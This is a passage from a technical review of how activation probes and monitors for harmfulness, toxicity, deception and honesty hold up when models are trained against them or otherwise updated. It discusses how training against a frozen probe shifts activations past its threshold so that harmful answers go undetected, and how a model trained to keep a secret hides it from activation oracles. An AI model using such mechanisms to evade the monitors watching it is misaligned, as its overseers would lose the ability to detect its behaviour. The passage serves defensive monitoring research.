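A rotation of 35° leaves 82% of the gap and lowers the AUROC by less than 0.01. A rotation of 80° leaves 17%, and the probe does only somewhat better than guessing. The same angle lowers the AUROC of a weaker probe more. For example, a 35° rotation lowers an AUROC of 0.89 to about 0.84.

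The original probe gives the same result for the last two rows. Distinguishing them requires a probe fitted on the trained model's own activations, so a fall in the original probe's AUROC does not show that the model has stopped representing the concept.

Real changes are often mixtures. Activations usually lie far from the origin, so a model that rotates them around the origin also moves the midpoint between the classes. Suppose the midpoint lies 20 spreads from the origin, at right angles to the probe. Rotating the activations 10° towards the probe's negative side moves the midpoint by $20 \sin 10° \approx 3.5$ spreads along the probe and hardly changes the gap between the classes. The AUROC would be 0.997, but the hit rate at the old threshold would be about 7%. A threshold can therefore stop working after a change that barely affects the ranking.

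The safest way to measure the angle is to take the difference between the two class averages in each model, on the same text, and compare those two directions. In most language models, a few activations have very large values and can dominate the result. When Tsatsos compared four models with their successors without rescaling, the cosine for one pair ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across different portions of the same data. Dividing both models' activations by the starting model's standard deviations made it stable. Comparing the weights of two fitted probes exaggerates the change. In the same four pairs, the cosine was 0.82 to 0.86 between the differences in class averages, but only 0.67 to 0.77 between the probes' weights.

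### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested what happens when a model is trained directly on a probe's score. The harmlessness experiments used two models that readily answered harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed. The honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

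The researchers fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign responses from BeaverTails, a public dataset with safety labels. At each of 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts from other datasets. The probe scored every answer token at layer 19, and training lowered the scores through the loss term described earlier. Training used LoRA, a common method that changes only a small set of added weights. For honesty, the researchers took labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers from the Liars' Bench benchmark, trained for 30 steps and combined the probe losses from 16 layers.

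They compared three ways of treating the probe during training:

- In the frozen regime, the original probe supplied the loss throughout.
- In the continuously updated regime, the probe kept its current weights after each training step and went through 2,000 more fitting steps on the changed model's activations.
- In the retrained regime, the researchers discarded the probe after each training step and fitted a new one from scratch.

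Both kinds of refitting used the same 1,500 labelled responses, which the researchers ran through the current model each time. Updating the probe therefore required no new labels, but the labels never covered the responses the model was learning to write.

For each run, the researchers chose the training step with the lowest harmfulness on 100 prompts, among those that kept 95% of the starting model's benchmark scores. They then tested that checkpoint on 40 other harmful prompts. A judge model again scored the answers from 0 to 1. These are the results for a single linear probe, together with the AUROC of a new linear probe fitted on each checkpoint afterwards:

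| Probe during training | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: AUROC of new probe | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: AUROC of new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09. Updating or retraining the probe therefore brought the behaviour close to that of a model with ordinary safety training, but freezing the probe left most of the harmful behaviour in place.

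The new probes' AUROC was almost the same in every row, which shows that harmfulness remained decodable. But a developer could have identified the runs that worked only from the harmfulness scores.

The frozen runs match the offset row in the earlier table, and the harmful responses crossed the threshold within a few training steps. The form of the loss may explain this. It penalises tokens in benign answers too and does not reward keeping the two classes apart, so moving all the activations in one direction satisfies it completely. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a conference abstract, reports the same shift across a fixed boundary, but its design is so similar that it may describe an earlier version of the same work rather than an independent replication.

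When the probe is refitted as the model trains, a uniform shift in activations no longer helps the model evade it, because the probe's boundary moves with the activations. The rotation of up to about 90° was measured between probe weights, which overstates rotation, so the original probe may have kept more of its accuracy than the cosine rule implies. The developer should measure the accuracy of both the original probe and the last probe used in training on the trained model.

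The researchers also trained against sets of 16 non-linear probes, which flag a token if any one probe does. With continuous updating, harmfulness fell to 0.01 for Mistral and 0.05 for Llama. New linear probes on these models had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87, down 0.03 and 0.02 from the starting models. These drops could be noise, since with 250 test examples per class, an AUROC near 0.89 has a standard error of about 0.015. With retraining, harmfulness on Llama was 0.22 with the 16-probe set and 0.10 with the single probe, so the set was not consistently better.

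New probes also continued to perform well on other datasets, including one not used in training or evaluation. AUROC for harmfulness fell by at most 0.06. These figures are for the best layer, but in the retrained regime harmfulness became harder to detect at some later layers.

These results don't fully show how well the probes handle the trained models' own answers, which mostly reinterpreted harmful requests instead of refusing them. A newly fitted probe gave one such answer, a harmless dessert recipe, a fairly low average score but scored the word "bomb" highest, so it was apparently responding to the word as well as to the harm. A developer should therefore collect and label the new kinds of answer and report the probe's results on them separately. The models did not become overcautious. They fully or partly refused at most 6% of 250 safe requests that contained alarming words.

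The researchers used MASK to measure honesty as the share of answers under pressure that did not contradict what the model said it believed. With continuous updating, this share rose from 0.47 to 0.63 for the linear probe, 0.70 for a set of 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 for a set of 16 linear probes. When asked to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the starting model invented whistleblowers, while a trained one challenged the premise. New probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on data similar to what they were fitted on, compared with 0.99 before training.

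The size of the honesty gain is less certain than that of the harmlessness gain. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its MASK score and reported that same score on the same 100 prompts, so luck probably inflates the gain. New honesty probes were also much weaker on MASK than on Liars' Bench, with a MASK AUROC of 0.73 on the starting model and 0.69 to 0.72 on the trained ones. A probe that weak on the starting model couldn't by itself confirm or refute an improvement on MASK.

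Later training can also undo the result. The researchers fine-tuned four of the probe-trained Llama checkpoints on 400 harmless conversations. In the one trained with the continuously updated set of 16, harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at about 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The checks therefore apply only to the exact weights the developer tested.

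### Drift without a readout reward

A probe can also fail after training that never involved it. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a public 7-billion-parameter model from the Olmo family through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, with a reward unrelated to probes. Their probes decoded associations stated in the prompt, such as which task belongs to which name, after the model had read some distracting text.

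Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted a probe on the base model and froze it. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, which suggests that part of the drop occurred because the old probe fit the new activations less well. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from rotation and how much from lost information, partly because a refitted probe may not extract all the available information.

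The model also got worse at the task, with its accuracy on prompts with ten associations falling from 0.59 to 0.51. A refitted probe showed no clear trend in a separate comparison at that difficulty. These results all come from one series of checkpoints.

Other training updates degrade a probe far less. Tsatsos fitted harmfulness probes on four base models (models without chat training) and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one a chat model and the other a reasoning model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts from other sources.

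These losses are smaller than the cosine rule predicts. For the reasoning model based on Llama, a newly fitted probe scored 0.930 and the rotation was 35°. From these values, the rule predicts about 0.886 for the base model's probe, which scored 0.897. Across the four reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available gap, compared with a predicted 82% to 86%. A probe's score changes only with movement along its weights, so part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the score. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory because there are only four families.

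To check whether the harmfulness direction had turned unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 other directions in the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Most turned about as far in the reasoning models. A 30° rotation in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that training acted on the probed concept.

The thresholds were less reliable after training. At the default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Since the ranking hardly changed, the likely cause is an upward shift in the scores. This shift led to more false alarms, whereas the shift in the frozen-probe experiments made the monitor miss harmful answers.

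In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested models trained with reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to the base models', and the AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe degraded much more under the same general kind of training. The two results do not conflict, because the concepts, models and measures differ, but neither gives a figure for "normal" drift that a developer could apply elsewhere.

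*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) similarly reports that storing the weights at lower precision left frozen monitors mostly intact, while fine-tuning a small set of weights often made them unreliable, though the effect varied widely between monitors. In many cases the signal survived but the old direction no longer lined up with it. Realigning the activations sometimes repaired the monitor without new labels. The paper recommends retesting monitors after any change to the weights, and collecting labels to refit them only if realignment fails.

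Sometimes training changes the concept itself. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents to change their beliefs. They fitted truth probes on unmodified Qwen3-14B and applied them to statements about whether people and things exist. The AUROC for telling real people and things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after fine-tuning. In Llama-3.3-70B it fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

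The fine-tuned Qwen model had become confused about what exists, and on average gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. If a probe measures what a model believes, its scores should change when the belief does. The labels in this test came from the facts, so the fall in AUROC combines the effects of a less accurate probe and a less accurate model, and doesn't by itself show that the Qwen probes had stopped working. To separate the two effects, a developer can ask the model the same questions and compare the probe's scores with the model's answers, as long as there is no reason to think the model is lying.

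### What the matched run adds

Without the matched run, a developer would blame all of this ordinary drift on the readout reward. Suppose the probe from the worked example gives these results on the stored text:

| | Starting model | Matched run | Run with readout reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, positive cases | +2.0 | +1.1 | −0.8 |
| Average score, negative cases | −2.0 | −2.1 | −3.2 |
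| Midpoint | 0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Gap | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Hit rate at 0 | 97.7% | 86.4% | 21.2% |

Ordinary training lowered the midpoint by 0.5 and shrank the gap by a fifth. The readout reward lowered the midpoint by a further 1.5 and shrank the remaining gap by a quarter. The reward therefore accounts for most of the shift in the midpoint but only about half of the reduction in the gap.

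The midpoint and the gap are better than the hit rate for this comparison, because equal shifts in the midpoint can change the hit rate by very different amounts. Moving the midpoint from 0 to −0.5 lowers the original probe's hit rate by about 4 points, while moving it from −1.5 to −2 lowers it by about 19. The same drift would therefore look almost harmless in one run and serious in the other.

Subtracting the matched run assumes that the two effects add up, which may not hold if the readout reward changes what the model writes and so what the other rewards act on. Results also vary between seeds. If three matched runs with different seeds have midpoints of −0.1, −0.5 and −1.6, an offset of −2.0 in a single run with the readout reward is not convincing evidence that the reward caused it. The developer should train with several seeds, both with and without the readout reward, and compare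 the two groups.

The ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments don't need a matched run. Their training objective contained only the probe loss and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the probe loss, training would leave the model unchanged, so the starting model is already the right comparison. In most reinforcement learning, the readout reward is one of several terms, so the matched run is necessary.

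### Training a model to lie detectably

All the experiments so far that used a probe in training pushed the probe's score down. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, an informal write-up of one researcher's project, instead describes training a model to make its deception easier to detect. The title refers to the view that developers should never train a model against the tools they use to inspect it.

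The researcher fitted a linear deception probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using role-play scenarios in which the model had an incentive to lie. The probe worked well on other role-play examples and on simple questions that the model was told to answer honestly or dishonestly. It did reasonably well on paired scenarios with and without an incentive to lie, and poorly on a scenario about insider trading. The researcher then fine-tuned the model on the same role-play examples to reduce the probe's classification errors, with a KL penalty to limit other changes. Earlier attempts without the penalty quickly left the model unable to write coherent text.

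Detection improved on held-out role-play examples, so the model had not merely memorised the training examples. But detection got worse on the other kinds of deception. Training seems to have strengthened some feature that marks deception only in the role-play scenarios.

The researcher suggests that the feature either had nothing to do with deception but coincided with it throughout the role-play data, or marked a real kind of deception that is rare in the other datasets, and gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of the first. Jayabahu's game showed how a probe fitted on one kind of context can learn a substitute for the concept. Fine-tuning against such a probe could then strengthen the substitute.

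Halving the LoRA rank from 64 to 32, which left fewer weights to adjust, kept the improvement on role-play and recovered some, but never all, of the accuracy on other datasets. Starting from a probe fitted on the simple questions gave similar or slightly worse results. The evidence is limited to one small model, and the researcher was more confident in the results than in their interpretation.

The experiment shows how testing the original probe only on the kind of data it was trained on can mislead. Someone who had tested the fine-tuned model only on role-play would have found a higher AUROC than before and concluded that the probe had become more reliable. The developer should therefore report results separately for each source of stored text, since an average could hide a loss on one source if results improved on another.

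A commenter on the write-up suggested repeating the fine-tuning with a probe that points in a random direction. If detection on other datasets fell just as much, the damage would come from pushing the activations so hard in any direction, not from choosing a role-play probe. The researcher had not run this test as of the last update.

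## Using held-out and refitted probes

When the original probe ranks the trained model's outputs badly, the developer can't tell whether the model now represents the concept in a way that probe misses or the concept has become impossible to decode. Two other probes help distinguish these cases. A held-out probe, fitted on the starting model and kept out of training, shows whether the damage is specific to the probe that supplied the reward. A refitted probe, fitted on the trained model's activations, shows whether a probe of that type can still decode the concept.

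### Combining the results

The developer scores the same labelled outputs with all three probes and compares the AUROCs. In the table, "high" means close to the AUROC of a probe fitted the same way on the starting model. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 before training and 0.79 afterwards counts as high.

| Original | Held-out | Refitted | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
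| High | High | High | Training left the ranking intact | Check the threshold and the behaviour labels |
| Low | High | High | The damage is specific to the probe used in training | Monitor with a different probe |
| Low | Low | High | The concept is decodable, but along a direction the older probes miss | Look for the same change in the matched run, then refit the monitor |
| Low | Low | Low | The information is gone, or the labels or type of probe no longer suit the model | Collect more labels, try other layers and non-linear probes |
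| High | Low | High | The two older probes measured different things, or training strengthened a shortcut that the original probe used | Test on cases where the concept and the shortcut disagree |
| High | High | Low | The refit went wrong | Add positive examples and refit |

The last row shows a failure of the refit, not a loss of information. The original probe is one of the probes that the refit could have produced, so if it still has an AUROC of 0.95 and a refitted probe of the same type at the same layer has 0.80, the refit missed a direction that exists. A refitted probe's AUROC is therefore only a lower bound on how decodable the concept is. The refitting data should also contain the same mix of prompts as the original fitting data, since Jayabahu's refitted probes changed drastically with the wording of the prompt alone.

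### Toxicity probes on Gemma

Wehner and Fritz ran all three kinds of probe after two kinds of training. They used the version of Gemma-3-1B, a small open-weight model from Google, that has no alignment training, because the chat version hardly ever writes toxic responses. The prompts asked it to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of about 2 million online comments. Every probe took its input from layer 20. They fitted each original probe on its own 500 examples, two held-out probes on other subsets of the data, and two refitted probes on the trained model's activations.

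The preference training compared three ways of choosing the better response for 10,000 prompts: the score of the text classifier that had labelled the probes' fitting data, the score of one probe, and the average score of ten probes. In the supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce 10,000 comments from the same collection, with a penalty from one probe, a penalty from ten probes that took turns, or no penalty. This fine-tuning was meant to reflect the situation of a developer who wants to train on unfiltered web text without making the model more toxic.

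| Training | Toxic responses | Original probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference training (0.23 toxic at the start)* | | | | |
| Text classifier | 0.11 | not used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| *Supervised fine-tuning (0.22 toxic at the start)* | | | | |
| No penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
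| One probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The table in their paper labels the "no penalty" row "Classifier", but their text describes it as ordinary fine-tuning.

Surprisingly, in preference training, the reward from a text classifier seems to have damaged the probes more than the reward from a probe did, even though the classifier reward did not involve a probe. Refitted probes had an AUROC of 0.770 after classifier training, compared with 0.926 after training on one probe's preferences. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores requires the model to tell preferred responses from rejected ones by the feature that the probe detects, so that feature remains useful to the model. Training on classifier preferences does not have this effect, because the model has no access to the representations behind the classifier's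 judgements.

This explanation has a gap. In both runs, the labeller chose between responses that the starting model had already written. The training loss depended only on the probabilities of those texts and had no term for layer 20, so the model had no more access to the probe's outputs than to the classifier's. The runs differed only in which responses the labeller preferred. A weaker version could still be true. The responses in the probe's pairs differ along a feature that the model already represents, so learning to tell them apart may strengthen that feature. Training only on pairs where the probe and the classifier agree would test this, but Wehner and Fritz did not do so.

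The labels are another possible explanation. The text classifier that labelled the probes' fitting data may also have labelled the trained models' responses. If so, the classifier-trained model was evaluated with the same measure it had learned to satisfy. Its remaining toxic responses may have been borderline cases just above the classifier's cut-off, which any probe would rank poorly. Its measured toxicity rate of 0.11 would also be too low. Relabelling the responses with a different classifier would show how much this matters.

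The refitted probes also did worse than the held-out probes in all three preference runs. We would expect the reverse if refitting adapts a probe to the new activations. A shortage of toxic examples could be the cause. If each refitted probe had 500 examples, as the original ones did, about 55 of them would have been toxic in the classifier run, compared with about 115 for the starting model. That is little data for a probe with more than a thousand weights. Wehner and Fritz conclude that a developer who can refit has little need for several probes, but their preference results don't support this well. Refitting recovered nothing in those runs, and by their calculation, using ten probes removed 90% of the held-out probes' ranking error.

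In the supervised fine-tuning, all nine AUROCs lie between 0.942 and 0.974. When the penalty used one probe, the original probe did slightly worse than in the run without a penalty, and the refitted probes did slightly better. Wehner and Fritz believe the penalty mainly shifted the scores by an offset, which a lower threshold would correct. They speculate that a gradient through the probe lets the model evade it directly. But the penalty also hardly changed the behaviour, since the model became much more toxic with or without it. The penalty applied the probe to the comments themselves, which may have been out of distribution because the probe was fitted on the model's own responses.

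### How noisy these AUROCs are

Wehner and Fritz measured the toxicity rate on 100 held-out prompts, but they do not give the number of examples behind the AUROCs. If they used the same 100 responses, the AUROC for the classifier-trained model would be based on 11 toxic responses and 89 clean ones. Moving one toxic response from the top of the ranking to the bottom would then lower the AUROC by 1/11, or about 0.09.

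A standard approximation for the uncertainty of an AUROC $A$ from $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_+\, n_-},$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. Here $Q_1$ estimates the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and $Q_2$ the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. For the held-out probes' AUROC of about 0.87, $A^2 = 0.757$, $Q_1 = 0.770$ and $Q_2 = 0.810$, so

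$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{0.113 + 0.130 + 4.63}{11 \times 89} \approx 0.0050, \qquad \text{SE} \approx 0.07.$$

The 95% range is about ±0.14, or from 0.73 to 1. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from having only 11 toxic responses. The standard error would still be 0.069 with unlimited clean responses, but it would be 0.022 with 1,000 responses, 110 of them toxic.

On the same assumption, the gap between 0.770 and 0.926 has a standard error of about 0.10, so it is about 1.6 standard errors. If the true AUROCs were equal, a gap that large would appear about 12% of the time. The gap between the held-out probes, 0.866 against 0.938, is less than one standard error. The gap from the ten-probe run (0.770 against 0.992) is about 2.5 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance, though the approximation is poor for AUROCs close to 1. About 320 responses per model would have given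 an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.156. An automatic classifier did the labelling, so this would have taken little extra work.

More test responses would not remove the variation between training runs. Wehner and Fritz trained each model with one seed, which they state as a limitation. Fine-tuning without a penalty produced a toxicity rate of 0.38 in their main results and 0.40 in a separate comparison of ways to combine probes. This difference of 0.02 is a hint of the variation, and it is close to the 0.03 that they report as the benefit of the penalty. In the same comparison, with the scheme they adopted for combining probes, raising the penalty strength a thousandfold lowered the toxicity rate from 0.37 to 0.34, but the rate was lowest at an intermediate strength. The preference result is therefore a reason to repeat the experiment with several seeds before preferring probe rewards.

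For comparison, *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested its probes for sabotage by AI models on a much larger set of 5,000 validation examples, half of them positive. None came from a source prompt that also appeared in the fitting data. At an AUROC of 0.87, a set that size gives a standard error of about 0.005. Instead of relying on the formula, a developer can resample the test outputs many times with replacement and recalculate every probe's AUROC on each resample. Because the probes score the same outputs, the difference between two probes' AUROCs is often more certain than either AUROC alone. For the same reason, averaging two held-out probes does little to reduce the uncertainty from having few toxic outputs.

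### What makes a held-out probe independent

A held-out probe is useful only if it can succeed where the original fails. A commenter on *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a forum post about training against interpretability tools, stated the underlying assumption that training on a probe may make that probe useless but leaves other, uncorrelated probes useful. It is difficult to establish that two probes are uncorrelated.

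Wehner and Fritz offer the angle between the probes as evidence. The weights of their ten probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, with a range of about 0.17 to 0.33, and they argue that such probes are less likely to share failure modes. But a cosine compares weights, whereas failures depend on scores. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between two probes' scores is

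$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\;\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}},$$

which equals the cosine only if the activations vary equally in every direction. Suppose that three uncorrelated directions matter, with variances of 25, 1 and 1, and that the probes' weights along them are $(1, \sqrt{3}, 0)$ and $(1, 0, \sqrt{3})$. The cosine is 1/4, the same as the average that Wehner and Fritz found. The correlation between the scores is 25/28, or 0.89. Rescaling each activation to unit variance, as they did, doesn't prevent this, because activations also vary together.

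The cosine does predict how much a held-out probe's score changes if training pushes the activations straight along the original probe's direction. If the two probes' weights have the same length, the held-out score changes by the cosine times as much as the original score. In the example, it would fall by 1 for every 4 that the original falls. But if training lowers the component that both probes share, both scores fall equally.

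Counting shared errors directly tests whether the held-out probe's errors are independent of the original's. Suppose the starting model writes 200 toxic responses and each probe misses 20 of them. If the misses were independent, the probes would share about 2. If they share 15, the held-out probe catches 5 of the 20 responses that the original misses. Those 20 matter most because training against the original probe leaves mainly the kinds of response it misses. Before training, the developer should therefore record the fraction of the original's misses that the held-out probe catches, alongside its overall AUROC.

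Fitting probes on different samples removes only one of several sources of shared error. Wehner and Fritz trained all their probes on labels from the same classifier. If that classifier tends to label sarcastic insults as harmless, every probe learns to do the same, and the held-out probes will agree with the original however far the behaviour has drifted. At least one held-out probe should be trained on labels from another source, such as human reviewers.

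The choice of layer also matters. Waldis (2026) found that language models encode information about toxicity most strongly in their lower layers, and that attributes such as threats behave differently from toxicity in general. A probe at a later layer than the original is not very independent of it, because each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a shift at layer 20 persists to layer 25 unless something in between cancels it. An earlier layer is a better choice when the reward gradient passes through the probe. Training still changes the weights there, but the loss does not score those activations.

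A different type of probe may catch errors that a linear probe can't. In *Telling FIBS*, probe architecture mattered more than the optimiser. Probes that combine several tokens reached validation losses of 0.049 and 0.066, compared with 0.241 and 0.339 for sets of probes fitted separately at each layer. If a linear probe fails both before and after refitting, a probe that combines tokens might still decode the concept.

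A held-out probe also loses its independence if a developer uses it to choose the final checkpoint. The developer then needs another probe that nobody consults until after that choice.

### Activation oracles

The second reader can be an activation oracle instead of a small classifier. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Its advantages are that it differs from a linear probe in almost every respect and that a developer can ask it about concepts without collecting labels. However, its own training can leave it unable to report a particular concept.

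Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies learned to give clues without naming the word, and others learned to refuse. The researchers then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations and another on the unmodified model's, using the same questions and procedure each time. This tests whether the oracle trained on a model that hides "leaf" is the best at finding "leaf" in that model.

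For the clue-giving models trained only on the word game, oracles trained on a model with the same secret were the least accurate. They named the secret word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 94% for the oracle trained on the unmodified model. Counting close associates of the word as correct raised these figures to 51%, 86% and 99%. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the reverse.

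A linear probe on these oracles' activations could still identify the secret word far above chance, but the later layers did not pass it on to the answer. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 alone restored more of the word's probability than undoing it anywhere else. One plausible reason the word was not passed on is that it was present throughout the oracle's training activations, so the oracle learned to treat it as background. Bersia and Gaintseva localise the effect but do not identify the exact computation behind it.

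The evidence covers one family of models, five words and artificial secrets, with no readout reward, and the differences were smaller for the models that refused. Still, the result conflicts with the usual advice to refit on the trained model. If training has given the model a persistent trait, an oracle refitted on that model might be the least able to report it. A developer should keep the oracle trained on the starting model and compare its answers with the refitted one's. Testing the refitted oracle only on other concepts would not reveal the problem, because the oracles kept much of their ability to read those.

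### What a successful refit leaves open

A high AUROC for a refitted probe means that the trained model's activations separate the labelled examples. Whether this also applies to the trained model's own outputs depends on where the examples came from. In the harmlessness experiments they came from a public dataset, so the refit did not test the new kinds of answer the trained model gave. Testing those requires gold labels on those outputs, which may be rare and open to dispute.

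A developer refitting a probe should run all the text through the trained model, so that the positives and negatives come from the same source. If the positives came from the starting model and the negatives from the trained one, the probe could succeed by recognising which model produced the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva describe a related problem with their own probes, which identified the secret word almost perfectly even when the conversation had nothing to do with it. Examples from the same fine-tuned model appeared in both the fitting and the test data, so the probes may have learned to recognise the model rather than the word. When bad outputs have become rare, the developer should prompt the trained model in ways that elicit more of them. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so these extra positives don't bias it, provided that they resemble the ones that matter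 and that the developer did not use a probe to select them.

For some concepts, the refit is almost certain to succeed. Toxicity is usually visible in the words, and any competent language model will represent whether a text contains insults. Wehner and Fritz call toxicity a conservative test case because it is easy to detect from outputs. A refitted toxicity probe may show little more than that the model can still process text. For deception, which may not be visible in the words, the same AUROC would be stronger evidence, but the labels would be harder to trust. Comparing the probe with a text classifier fitted on the same outputs shows how much the activations add.

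The refitted AUROC also doesn't show whether training worked, since it was almost the same in the single-probe harmlessness runs whether or not the behaviour had improved. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* includes runs against sets of 16 non-linear probes, on two models and with three ways of treating the probes. The AUROC of new linear probes fell by 0.02 to 0.04 in all six combinations. Each fall is small enough to be noise, but the consistency suggests a slight real loss that the single-probe runs did not show.

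Small changes in AUROC near chance are harder to interpret. *Grokking in multi-probe DPO*, an informal write-up, describes preference training on Qwen3.6-27B with a hallucination probe and a reasoning probe. Over 200 steps, the AUROC of freshly fitted probes rose from 0.472 to 0.528, which the write-up interprets as learning along a direction that the original probes missed. But the original hallucination probe scored about 0.50 on this data from the start, so it was already at chance before training and could not show a loss of accuracy. If the two measurements were independent, a rise of this size would exceed two standard errors only with more than 400 test examples of each class, and the write-up doesn't give the size of its test set. Its behavioural checks used 25 examples per task.

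In the same write-up, the first analysis gave identical probe scores at every checkpoint because the software had failed to load the fine-tuned weights without reporting an error, so the probes were scoring the starting model. The researchers corrected the names under which the software had saved the weights, then added a test that compares the starting and fine-tuned models' outputs on the same input and stops if they don't differ. The largest difference was 0.000 before the fix and 0.654 after it. Without such a test, this error would make every probe appear exactly as accurate as before training.

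Refitted probes also need their own controls, such as the random-label test that Bau Lab's *Tutorial* recommends. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies this idea at each checkpoint it examines. It pairs every real probe with a control probe, repeats the fitting on three random subsets of the data, and subtracts the average control result from the average real one. This difference was more stable than the real probe's result alone when the amount of fitting data was reduced. That matters for a developer whose trained model produces few bad outputs, because the starting model's probe and the refitted one will often have been fitted on different numbers of positives.

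Even a well-controlled refitted probe measures only what the activations contain. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that preference training against toxicity barely changed the parts of a model that produce toxic text. The model had learned to avoid activating those parts, and the researchers could easily reactivate them. Wehner and Fritz say they cannot tell whether their probe-trained model stopped producing toxic content internally or kept detectable toxic representations while writing inoffensive text.

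## Testing whether the concept still drives behaviour

A probe can have a perfect AUROC on a model that doesn't use the information the probe detects. The checks so far compare scores with labels, so they can't rule this out. To test whether the model uses the information, the developer changes the activations directly and sees whether the model's answers change, both before and after training.

### How a probe can stay accurate when the concept stops mattering

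Suppose a model either lies or tells the truth, and let $z$ be the log-odds of lying. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 along the direction to be tested, $d$ the difference between the average activations for the two classes, and $g$ the gradient of $z$ with respect to the activations at the probe's layer. A small change $\Delta$ in the activations changes $z$ by about $g \cdot \Delta$. When the concept goes from absent to present, the movement along $u$ therefore changes $z$ by about

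$$(u \cdot d)\,(u \cdot g).$$

The concept's effect on the log-odds of lying is the product of two factors. The first is the gap, meaning how far the concept moves the activations along the direction, and a probe's accuracy depends on it. The second is how strongly the later layers respond to that movement, which doesn't affect the probe. If the gap is 4 and the response is 0.5, the concept adds 2 to the log-odds, which raises a 10% chance of lying to about 45%. If training cuts the response to zero but leaves the gap at 4, the concept adds nothing, but the probe's AUROC stays the same.

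Reinforcement learning can change the response because it also updates the layers above the probe. When the probe's score is part of the loss, it gives those layers no gradient. A KL penalty does give them a gradient, which pushes them to cancel the effect the altered activations would have had on the output.

### Post-training that changes answers but not probes

Ordinary post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, can produce this gap between probes and answers. *Represented but misread* compared six pretrained models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. It asked each model whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and scored the answer using the probabilities of the two answer words. Because these scores are graded, an AUROC can be computed for the answers even if the model gives the same answer every time.

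The study reports sensitivity as $d'$, which converts to AUROC by the formula given earlier. Probes had a median AUROC of about 0.83 on short chat messages, 0.97 on newspaper segments and over 0.99 on textbook summaries. The models' answers were often close to chance, and some were clearly below it, meaning that the model ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. For Gemma 3 12B on textbook summaries, the AUROC of the answers fell from about 0.88 to 0.68. The answers still got worse on average when the researcher reworded the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts.

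A developer using probes would have reached different conclusions depending on which tokens they probed. Probes on the text's own tokens transferred well across post-training. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, probes fitted on one version lost much of their accuracy on the other, and in four of the six model families even newly fitted probes became somewhat less accurate after post-training. Simple word-frequency classifiers matched or beat the probes, so the information that the models failed to use was mostly visible in the wording.

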